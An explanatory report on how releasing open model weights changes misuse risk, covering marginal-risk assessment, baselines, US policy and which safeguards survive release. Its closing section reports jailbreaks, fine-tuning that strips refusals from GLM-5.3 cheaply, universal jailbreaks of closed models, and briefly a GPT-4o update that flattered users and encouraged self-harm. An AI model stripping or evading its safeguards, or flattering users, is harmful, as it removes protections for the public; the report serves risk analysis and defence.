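# How open-weight release changes the misuse risk of foundation models

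## Open-weight models and the question about misuse

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, change it and share it, and the developer cannot monitor what they do with it or take it back. This freedom helps researchers, businesses and public bodies, but it also helps criminals, and developers and governments disagree about how much. Much of the disagreement is about whether open release mainly helps people who already carry out attacks, or mainly enables people who could not attack before and leaves defenders less time to react.

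A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The same model may translate a letter, summarise a contract and repair computer code. During training, a computer processes an enormous quantity of text or images and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to guide. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far fewer examples, to change its abilities or behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of the original training, so anyone who holds the weights can modify the model without paying to train it from scratch.

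Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use. Developers build some of them into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, and ban users. Filters, monitoring, and bans depend on the developer running the service, so they do not apply to a downloaded copy. Someone with a copy can also try to train the model to stop refusing.

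### Open, closed and open-source

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service its developer controls. Bengio and colleagues list different degrees of access: models a company keeps to itself, models the public reaches through an app, models programmers can call from their own software, and models customers may fine-tune on the company's terms. In every case, the company keeps the weights.

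Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, concede that a simple split between open and closed models is reductive, but they use it because a developer gives up exclusive control when the weights become public. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the line at the same point, after which the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access or shut the system down.

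People often call downloadable models "open source", but most of them don't qualify. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It also requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Llama falls short because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and publishes code for running the models but not for training them. Nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without the training code and data, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that "open source" therefore often overstates how transparent a release is.

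The missing pieces matter much less for misuse, though. A fraudster doesn't need to rebuild a model, only to run its weights with ordinary software. A licence doesn't offer much protection either. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence terms explicitly prohibited. Open-weight and fully open-source models therefore raise nearly the same question about misuse, even though they differ a good deal in what outsiders can learn from them.

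### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that set open foundation models apart from closed ones: broader access, greater customisability, local use, irreversible release and weak monitoring.

Open-weight release broadens access by definition, and access can spread further than the developer planned. Meta intended its first LLaMA model for approved researchers, but the weights leaked to the public in March 2023. Many people who can download a model still lack the expertise or computing power to use it.

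Customisability includes fine-tuning a model and shrinking it to run on cheaper hardware. Some closed developers also offer fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 in January 2024, but their customers work within limits set by the company, which holders of the weights do not face. Local use lets a bank or hospital run the model on its own computers without sending confidential records to anyone, and it gives a fraud ring the same privacy.

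The decision to release a model's weights is so serious because it cannot be undone. A developer can ask hosting sites to remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues think removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a motivated person will find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix, because users of an open-weight model may never install the corrected version, whereas the developer of a closed model can correct a flaw for all users at once.

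Monitoring of open models is weak but possible. People run these models on their own machines, on rented general-purpose cloud computers, or through companies that specialise in hosting models. By default the developer sees none of this activity. But the specialised hosts know which models they are running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with them on some forms of monitoring.

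### What open release is good for

Most of the benefits come from these same properties. Customisability lets people adapt a model to a language or trade that its developer ignored, and decide for themselves what counts as acceptable behaviour, which a handful of companies would otherwise decide. Wide access lowers the cost of entering the market. Scientists benefit because several kinds of research on how models work and how to make them safe require the weights. Closed developers also regularly retire old models, which makes experiments on them hard to repeat.

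Open-weight models also benefit security. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that defenders have fine-tuned open models into tools that detect cyber threats, and that outside auditors can check a developer's safety claims. Developers of closed models benefit as well, since they frequently adopt techniques and safety practices that began with open-weight models, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

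Some of these benefits have limits. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers need training data as well as weights to study, for instance, where a model's biases come from, and that open developers generally lack the user feedback that helps closed developers improve their products. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they inferred it from research on open-source software and open science. Bengio and colleagues judge that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, but the question is harder for capable models.

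### Amplification, wider access and faster change

Release could add to misuse in three ways, and an ordinary email scam is enough to illustrate them.

Amplification means that people who could already attack do so more often, more cheaply or with more success. For example, a fraudster who spends an hour writing each convincing email to a company's accounts department could send fifty in a morning if a model drafted them.

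Wider access means that people who could not mount an attack before become able to. For example, the fraudster's cousin, who writes no English, can now run that scheme against British firms by using a model that writes English fluently.

Faster change means that new attack capabilities spread sooner, leaving defenders less time to adapt. For example, many firms teach their staff to spot scam emails by their clumsy spelling. Firms have time to update this advice if only a few gangs send fluent emails at first, but not if every gang starts doing so in the same month.

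Total harm can rise by the same amount whether existing offenders do more or new ones join them. Suppose that 100 fraudsters each send 10 convincing emails a day. A tool that makes each of them ten times as productive raises the total from 1,000 to 10,000. So does a tool that brings in 900 more fraudsters who each send 10. The recipients would notice no difference, but the police would, because arresting ten fraudsters would stop a tenth of the emails in the first case and only a hundredth in the second.

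The distinction goes back to a forecast made before the current generation of models. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) predicted that progress in AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of threats. The new threats would include attacks that people could not otherwise carry out, such as imitating a particular person's voice or steering every drone in a swarm, and attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems themselves. Attacks would also typically become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace, and would more often exploit flaws in AI systems. The paper expected AI to ease the trade-off attackers had long faced between sending many crude messages and sending a few well-researched ones.

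Brundage and colleagues placed both amplification and wider access in their first category, the expansion of existing threats, but derived them from different properties of AI. Once a system does a task more cheaply than a person and copies of it spread, more people can afford attacks that rely on that task. If more computing power also lets the system complete more tasks, those who could already afford such attacks can carry them out far more often, including against targets that were not worth the trouble before. Their main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker researches a victim and writes a tailored message. They foresaw that the attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language.

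They added a psychological route, in which people who feel anonymous or distant from their victims may be more willing to attack. Someone who already had the skill and only now becomes willing falls under amplification, although that person would appear in crime statistics as a new offender.

Brundage and colleagues gave less attention to faster change in their 2018 forecast. They observed that AI developments diffuse rapidly, with other researchers reproducing many new algorithms in days or weeks, but they treated this mostly as a reason why attackers would multiply. Timing is more prominent in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which examines what happens as training a model to a given standard becomes cheaper. It distinguishes an "access effect", by which more actors can reach a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", by which an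 actor with a fixed budget reaches a higher one. In its illustration, a large investor gains a capability first, and a private individual gains it last, once training has become cheap enough. Open release shortens that wait because the individual no longer has to pay for the training.

Both works discuss AI progress in general rather than the release of weights. A closed model can also help a fraudster draft faster. The risk attributable to an open-weight release is its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the misuse already possible with closed models, earlier open models and other tools.

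### Where official texts run the effects together

Official writing on open weights seldom separates these effects. Bengio and colleagues write that open weights can worsen misuse "by allowing more actors to leverage and augment existing capabilities". "More actors" means wider access, and "augment existing capabilities" sounds like amplification, at least if the capabilities are the attackers', but the sentence doesn't specify whose they are. NTIA had used almost the same words in 2024, but clearly meant the models' capabilities, which a wider range of people would use and build on to make something more dangerous.

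By November 2026 the phrase had shifted again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, refers to a wider range of actors augmenting "their existing capabilities", under a heading about lowering barriers for well-resourced malicious actors. Its reason for singling out well-resourced actors is sound, since running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill. But groups with money and expertise had often already overcome the barriers, so the gain for them may be mostly amplification. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, emphasises the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors, which is closer to wider access.

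NTIA separates the effects when it discusses particular dangers. It worries that open weights could lower the barrier to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for non-experts. For cyberattacks, it says the added risk probably depends on what the attackers could already do, and that fine-tuning may most help those who attack often enough to have plenty of training data.

### Why the difference matters

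The usual test is an uplift study, which compares how people perform a task with a model and with a baseline such as the internet alone. The effects it can detect depend on who takes part. If beginners fail both with and without the model, the study has found no sign of wider access, but the same model might halve the time an expert needs. A study of experts can detect that time saving but not wider access, because experts would have finished the task anyway. Neither design measures faster change, which depends on when an ability first appears in a closed model, when people can download a model that has it, and how long defenders need to respond.

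Zhang finds that developers routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated or inconsistent, and proposes that they specify six things about the attacker before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The proposal is modelled on medical trials, in which researchers commit to an analysis plan in advance. Zhang considers the practice most urgent for open-weight developers, who cannot withdraw a model if their assumptions prove wrong.

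Defences divide in a similar way. To counter amplification, defenders need filters that can handle far more attacks and investigators who pursue the groups responsible for most of them. Wider access makes it more valuable to guard whatever a newcomer still lacks after downloading the model. In biology that can mean the physical materials, and Bengio and colleagues list screening orders for synthetic DNA as one measure. When change is faster, defenders need more time. A developer can give them some by releasing a model to selected users first and to the public later, provided that the early users include the people who have to repair what the model can break.

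## How to calculate the risk that a release adds

To find the marginal risk of a release, an assessor compares what would happen if the developer published the weights with what would happen if it did not. Only one of these will happen, so the assessor has to estimate the other. Careful assessors can disagree widely about the same model because they have different attackers in mind or make different assumptions about which tools those attackers already have. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of open language models that provide accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. An assessor who looks only at the models' answers may be alarmed, while one who knows that the same information is on the public internet may see no added risk.

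### The six steps

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework that makes such assumptions explicit. They adapted it from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding how to protect it.

In the framework's first step, threat identification, the assessor names a particular form of misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and specifies who the attackers are and what resources they have. "Cyberattacks" is too broad a category, because finding software flaws and writing malicious programs need separate analyses, and a lone hacker works differently from a state agency.

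The next two steps are to assess existing risk and existing defences, both as if open models did not exist. Existing risk is the harm that this kind of misuse already does. Existing defences may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material. An assessor who skips these two steps may blame a model for harm that would have happened anyway, or count attacks that a spam filter would have stopped.

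The fourth step is to gather evidence of marginal risk. A filter that catches phishing emails may catch them whether a person or a model wrote them, in which case the model adds little risk. But police who can investigate a limited number of abuse images may be unable to cope if models generate many more. The assessor can also compare the open model with a closed one, though Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe. Users sometimes get around a closed model's safeguards, so the assessor has to examine how well those safeguards work.

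In the fifth step, ease of defending against new risks, the assessor considers how defenders will respond. They may adapt old protections or build new ones, sometimes with the help of open models. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer, such as how quickly models will improve, how much they will cost to run and how fast attackers will adopt them.

### What the framework showed in 2024

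Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven kinds of misuse: biological attacks, cyberattacks, voice-cloning scams, spear phishing, disinformation, sexual images made without the subject's consent, and child sexual abuse material. For each, they chose one earlier study that discussed openness and judged whether it had completed each step of the framework.

| Step | Complete | Partial | Absent |
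|---|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Existing risk | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Existing defences | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Evidence of marginal risk | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ease of defending against new risks | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Nearly all the studies described a threat clearly, but few showed how much open models added to it. Only a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, completed all six steps. It had a baseline because it had estimated how common such material already was. The study of disinformation showed that models made propaganda cheaper to write, but it did not analyse the cost of distribution, which Kapoor and colleagues thought likely to be much larger.

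These results don't show that the risks were small. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be sound, but doesn't by itself demonstrate an increase in risk. They selected only one study for each kind of misuse and didn't require it to compare open models with anything. Some of the studies were meant to answer other questions.

Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two threats themselves. They found considerable marginal risk in sexual images made without consent, but judged it low in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for finding flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to do so. Closed models offered similar help, and both ChatGPT and Meta's open Llama 2 spotted the flaw in a sample of vulnerable code. The developer of a closed model could watch for such requests, but would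 struggle to tell a criminal from a programmer checking their own work. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to the systems they were protecting.

The low estimate explicitly assumed that defenders would keep their advantage in tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved greatly since February 2024, so assessors would have to test both assumptions again before relying on the estimate.

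Even a complete analysis is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and that it covers only dangers people have already identified.

### A formula for expected harm

The framework lists what an assessor needs to know, but does not combine the answers into a quantity. A simple formula can do that. For each group of attackers, over a period such as a year:

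Expected harm = people × attempts per person × chance of success × damage per success

The total risk is the sum over all groups. The marginal risk of a release is the total with the release minus the total without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same four factors to model several kinds of cyberattack.

Amplification changes the last three terms for people who can already attack. A model may let them make more attempts, succeed more often, or choose richer and better-defended victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls these gains volume uplift, efficacy uplift and target uplift.

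Wider access changes the number of people who attack, or raises a group's chance of success from zero. A group with no chance of success adds nothing to the total risk, however large it is, but its size matters once it has even a slight chance.

An example with invented figures shows how the two effects compare. Suppose that 100 skilled attackers each make 10 attempts a year, and that every success does $50,000 of damage. Without AI tools, 20% of their attempts succeed, so they do $10 million of damage a year through 200 successes. A newly released model raises their success rate to 30%, which adds 100 successes and $5 million of damage a year.

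Suppose also that 10,000 novices make one attempt each, and each success causes $20,000 in damage. None succeeds without AI, but 2% do with the new model, which adds 200 successes and $4 million in damage. In this example, wider access creates more new victims than amplification but slightly less financial damage. Total harm rises from $10 million to $19 million.

Now suppose that existing tools had already raised success rates to 28% for the skilled attackers and 1.5% for the novices before the release. The release then adds only two percentage points for the skilled group and half a point for the novices. The added risk from each group falls to $1 million.

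| | Skilled attackers | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Success without AI tools | 20% | 0% |
| Success with existing tools | 28% | 1.5% |
| Success after the release | 30% | 2% |
| Harm added, compared with no AI tools | $5 million | $4 million |
| Harm added, compared with existing tools | $1 million | $1 million |

In both comparisons, the model is equally capable and harm after its release is $19 million. But an assessor attributes $9 million of that harm to the release under one baseline and $2 million under the other.

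The formula covers a single period, so it has no term for faster change, whose effect appears over several years. Suppose defenders need two years to finish an upgrade that would cancel the extra $9 million a year. If the developer releases the model today, the public suffers $18 million of extra harm before the upgrade is ready. Waiting a year reduces that to $9 million if defenders start work today.

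### Why the numbers are hard to obtain

An attack usually takes several steps, and its chance of success depends on all of them. If an attacker has an 80% chance at each of five independent steps, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time. A model that makes one step certain raises this to about 41%. But if a novice has no chance at one of the steps, help with the other four doesn't raise the chance of success at all. A model that does impressively well on part of a task may therefore increase harm a lot or not at all.

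Small changes also require large trials to measure. If 50 novices attempted an attack, each with the 2% chance of success from the example, there is roughly a 36% chance that none would succeed and the trial would give no sign that the model had helped. To distinguish 2% from 1.5% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need more than 10,000 people in each of two groups, even though that difference was worth $1 million a year in the example.

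Researchers therefore rely partly on informed judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that starts by estimating harm from attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how a model's performance on particular tests would change each term in the formula, and express their uncertainty as a range. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the total each time, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. This produces a spread of possible harms instead of one falsely precise figure. The accuracy of the estimate still depends on whether the experts can translate a test score into a criminal's chance of success.

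A one-in-a-million chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 million, but few governments would treat the two alike. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) observe that catastrophic outcomes are hard to quantify because they are rare and there is little evidence about them. They consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than absolute (total) risk, because a comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the underlying probabilities.

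### When the baseline keeps rising

The most serious objection to marginal risk is that, over many releases, each open model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. In the example, the tools that had already raised skilled attackers' success to 28% might include earlier open models.

Suppose that ten models are released one after another in a world that starts without AI tools. Each raises the skilled attackers' success rate by two percentage points and the novices' by half a point, which adds $2 million of annual harm compared with the model before it. A rule that allowed any release adding less than $3 million would permit all ten. After the tenth release, skilled attackers would succeed 40% of the time and novices 5%, and annual harm would have tripled from $10 million to $30 million. Although each assessment would have been correct, none would have measured the total increase of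 $20 million.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this process to the story of the frog that does not notice its water slowly heating up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice between two baselines. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as they improve. The paper found that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which baseline applies.

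Each contributor's marginal contribution can be zero even when the total harm is large. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, any two of which would provide enough exposure to cause a fatal disease. Each company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. Similarly, if two developers released equally dangerous open models in the same week, each could argue that attackers would have had the other's model anyway.

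Several companies' policies allow this reasoning. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to their competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft specifically counted available open-weight models among the existing tools. Meta reserved its "critical" category for cases in which a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model", so two equally capable models might both fall outside it because neither would be strictly necessary. OpenAI also compared its gpt-oss models with existing ones before releasing their weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised this comparison as "a moving target".

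It makes sense to compare a new model with existing ones because, if criminals can already download an equally capable model and use it just as easily, withholding another would prevent little harm and would deprive everyone else of its benefits. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* rejects this argument as an excuse. It asks readers to imagine a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and objects to judging that danger only by what it adds to the dangers others create. The analogy works best where harms accumulate. A second, identical laboratory would nearly double the risk because it could have its own accident, but releasing a second, identical open model would not necessarily double the number of attacks, since an attacker may need only one.

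Two models are rarely perfect substitutes, so a company that weakens its safeguards to match a competitor's can still increase total misuse. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions that would have to hold for total misuse to stay the same: attackers would have to know about the competitor's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker who uses a popular closed model may not know that a more obscure open one would help more, or may lack the hardware to run it.

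### Fixed baselines, running totals and thresholds

A fixed baseline keeps the effect of earlier releases in the calculation. Assessors compare every new model with the tools available on one chosen date. In the ten-model example, the last assessment would then show the full $20 million increase.

If ten developers released models in turn, a fixed baseline would attribute the risk added by the first nine to the tenth. Even a model weaker than tools already in circulation would seem to cause millions of dollars of harm, although withholding it would prevent almost none. A fixed baseline is therefore useful for measuring how dangerous AI has become, but it is a poor way to decide whether one release matters.

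With cumulative accounting, assessors still measure each release against existing tools, but somebody adds up the results. It is hard to say who would do this, since companies know little about their competitors' models and safeguards. Williams and colleagues think a gradual rise in risk is especially likely to go unnoticed if no regulator or other body monitors the total. Measurement error can also hide a rise. If a typical trial cannot detect an increase of $2 million, ten developers may each report that they found no increase, and the running total will be zero. A simple sum would also miscount overlapping models, like the pair released in the same week. It would be better to periodically measure all available tools together against the original baseline.

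Absolute thresholds limit total risk directly. The *International AI Safety Report* argues that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they analyse marginal risk. In the ten-model example, if society would tolerate no more than $20 million of annual harm, the fifth release would reach the limit and the sixth would exceed it, even if it added little by itself.

This approach matters more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them if the total risk proves too high. For that reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that comparing a release with the developer's previous open model is not enough, and warns that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially. Thresholds can affect releases. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Meta judged one model to be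 above its "high risk" threshold before mitigation and not suitable for open release in its current form.

Setting a threshold still leaves the problems of measuring risk and deciding what to do once other people's models have crossed the threshold. Blocking the next release would stop the total risk from growing but could not reduce it. Stronger defences could reduce it, because they make attacks less likely to succeed even when attackers keep the old models. The *International AI Safety Report* also says that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable.

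It makes sense to report two risk figures for every open release. The first would compare the risk after release with the risk from what attackers can already use, to show how much risk withholding the model would prevent. The second would compare the risk after release with the risk on a fixed date, to show whether the total has become intolerable. Even when a release adds little risk, a large increase since the fixed date should still count as a problem.

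Neither figure will stay accurate for long. Tse and colleagues warn that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm will follow, because users can fine-tune a model further and weaken its safeguards. They recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change a model's training, design, tools or manner of release. They would reserve the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, which makes sense because no existing model would provide a comparable baseline.

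### The American decision to wait for evidence

The US government adopted the language of marginal risk in 2024. That July, the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), a study of open models that President Biden had ordered the previous October. The agency compared the risk of open models with that of closed models, other existing technologies and smaller AI models. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), although it acknowledged that some small models perform well.

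NTIA considered restricting the release of weights, monitoring the situation while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommends monitoring. The government would collect evidence through research and, if appropriate, compulsory audits. It would also develop indicators of risk and thresholds for action, and track how long open models took to match closed ones. If the evidence became strong enough, the government could restrict access to certain models or take other measures.

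One proposed warning sign was the performance of the best closed models. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA expected open models to show similar abilities within months or years, so a dangerous ability in a closed model would give the government some notice. The agency also recognised that if the government waited, proof of a serious risk might arrive only after someone had developed or released a model that posed it, which could be too late if the weights were open.

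By 2026 the US government was reviewing some advanced models before release, but it had not adopted a general restriction on American open weights. In June President Trump signed an order that allowed the government to access certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On August 4 the White House showed leading companies a framework for this testing. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that participation would be voluntary and open models would be exempt. According to Xinhua, the framework covered closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, but officials might later review an open model whose capabilities increased sharply.

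This arrangement partly resembles the NTIA's proposal, since tests of closed models could warn officials about what open models may soon be able to do. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government uses the results this way. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the administration had not published the framework and that it remained unclear which models the framework covered.

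Competition with China has become a larger part of the argument. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the leading American models. Reports followed that some officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. PPC Land's *anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 organisations that signed a letter defending open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) names Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive denied ever advocating a ban. Chinese officials have also considered limits. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes a meeting at which China's Commerce Ministry and several AI companies discussed curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public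 release.

The evidence that the NTIA wanted in 2024 is still scarce. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open models compared with closed ones among the field's unresolved questions. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models, although any estimate of marginal risk depends on that comparison.

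## Which safeguards survive once weights are public

How much a release adds to misuse depends partly on which safeguards still work afterwards. Monitoring, filters, account bans and withdrawal depend on the developer's servers, so they don't work on copies run elsewhere. Trained refusals remain in the released weights, but anyone who has the weights can easily remove them. A developer can limit the model's knowledge so that it gives little help with a dangerous task even when it complies. This limit may last longer than refusals, because an attacker has to teach the model something new to overcome it.

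Most developers rely on server-side safeguards and refusals. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.ai launched its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring can protect Z.ai's own service, but when someone runs the weights on other machines, only the trained refusals remain.

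### Safeguards on the developer's servers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not have reversed a release of gpt-oss-120b in the same way, since it is an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues make this comparison in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of 16 unsolved problems in making open models safer.

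A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but users can leave it off. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A business could use such a filter to stop customers from misusing a chatbot it builds on an open model, but a criminal who runs the model privately has no reason to install one.

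Until a developer releases the weights, it controls the servers and so can also choose who uses the model. Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### How well refusals hold

Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves much of its knowledge in place, so people who hold the weights can reverse the training without teaching the model the dangerous material. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

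Some models help with dangerous tasks even without modification. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Because SaferAI was doing legitimate research, this also suggests that strict refusals can hinder defenders.

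The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found more mixed results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that each clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. But it refused none of 10 tasks that involved developing an exploit over many steps and had no openly malicious purpose.

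SaferAI and CAISI may have reached different results because they worded their tasks differently. If SaferAI's tasks also stated no harmful purpose, its finding matches CAISI's on exploit development. Attackers do not need to state their purpose, so tests that leave it out are probably the better guide to misuse by anyone who takes a little care.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether each model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. It tested the American models with their developers' filters on, as the public receives them, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards in its weights. The results therefore show what an ordinary user of each model would encounter, but part of the gap may come from the filters rather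 than from better refusal training.

CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also left Kimi K3's safeguards in place, so its results may also understate how easily people could misuse that model. Those safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting exploit development or offensive operations.

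Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques for getting around GLM-5.3's safeguards succeeded in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, an independent blogger's analysis, adds that Anthropic tried three techniques, 50 times each. Two of them were impossible on Claude through its programming interface, because users do not have the necessary control over the model. The third succeeded in 32 of 50 tests on GLM-5.3 and failed on Claude. This third result is the fairest comparison of how the two developers' safeguards respond to the same attack, while the other two mainly show what attackers gain from holding the weights.

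Anthropic also produced a modified copy of GLM-5.3. According to Vonk, the original refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the modified copy refused 2% to 12% and performed no worse on science questions. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing and estimated that an experienced team could do the same for about $1,200.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk points out that a genuine safety concern can also be convenient for the company that raises it. But the weights are public, so outsiders can check the central claim, and other people had put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

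Those modified copies matter more than the $4,400. Removing refusals takes some skill, which novices may lack, but only one person has to do it. After that, novices can download the result and pay nothing for the modification, although they would still have to rent data-centre hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.3. Refusals in an open model therefore limit wider access mainly until somebody publishes a copy without them.

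Closed models' safeguards also fail. UK AISI's expert testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many requests, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It elicited prohibited cyber content for every malicious query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks across Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web.

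These failures support Kapoor and colleagues' warning against assuming that closed release is safe. But once a closed developer fixes a weakness or bans the people exploiting it, attackers have to find another way in, while anyone with a modified open model can keep using it indefinitely.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering means removing material on a dangerous subject before a model trains on it. A model gets most of its core knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Knowledge is hard to erase once a model has it, so filtering is meant to keep the model from learning it.

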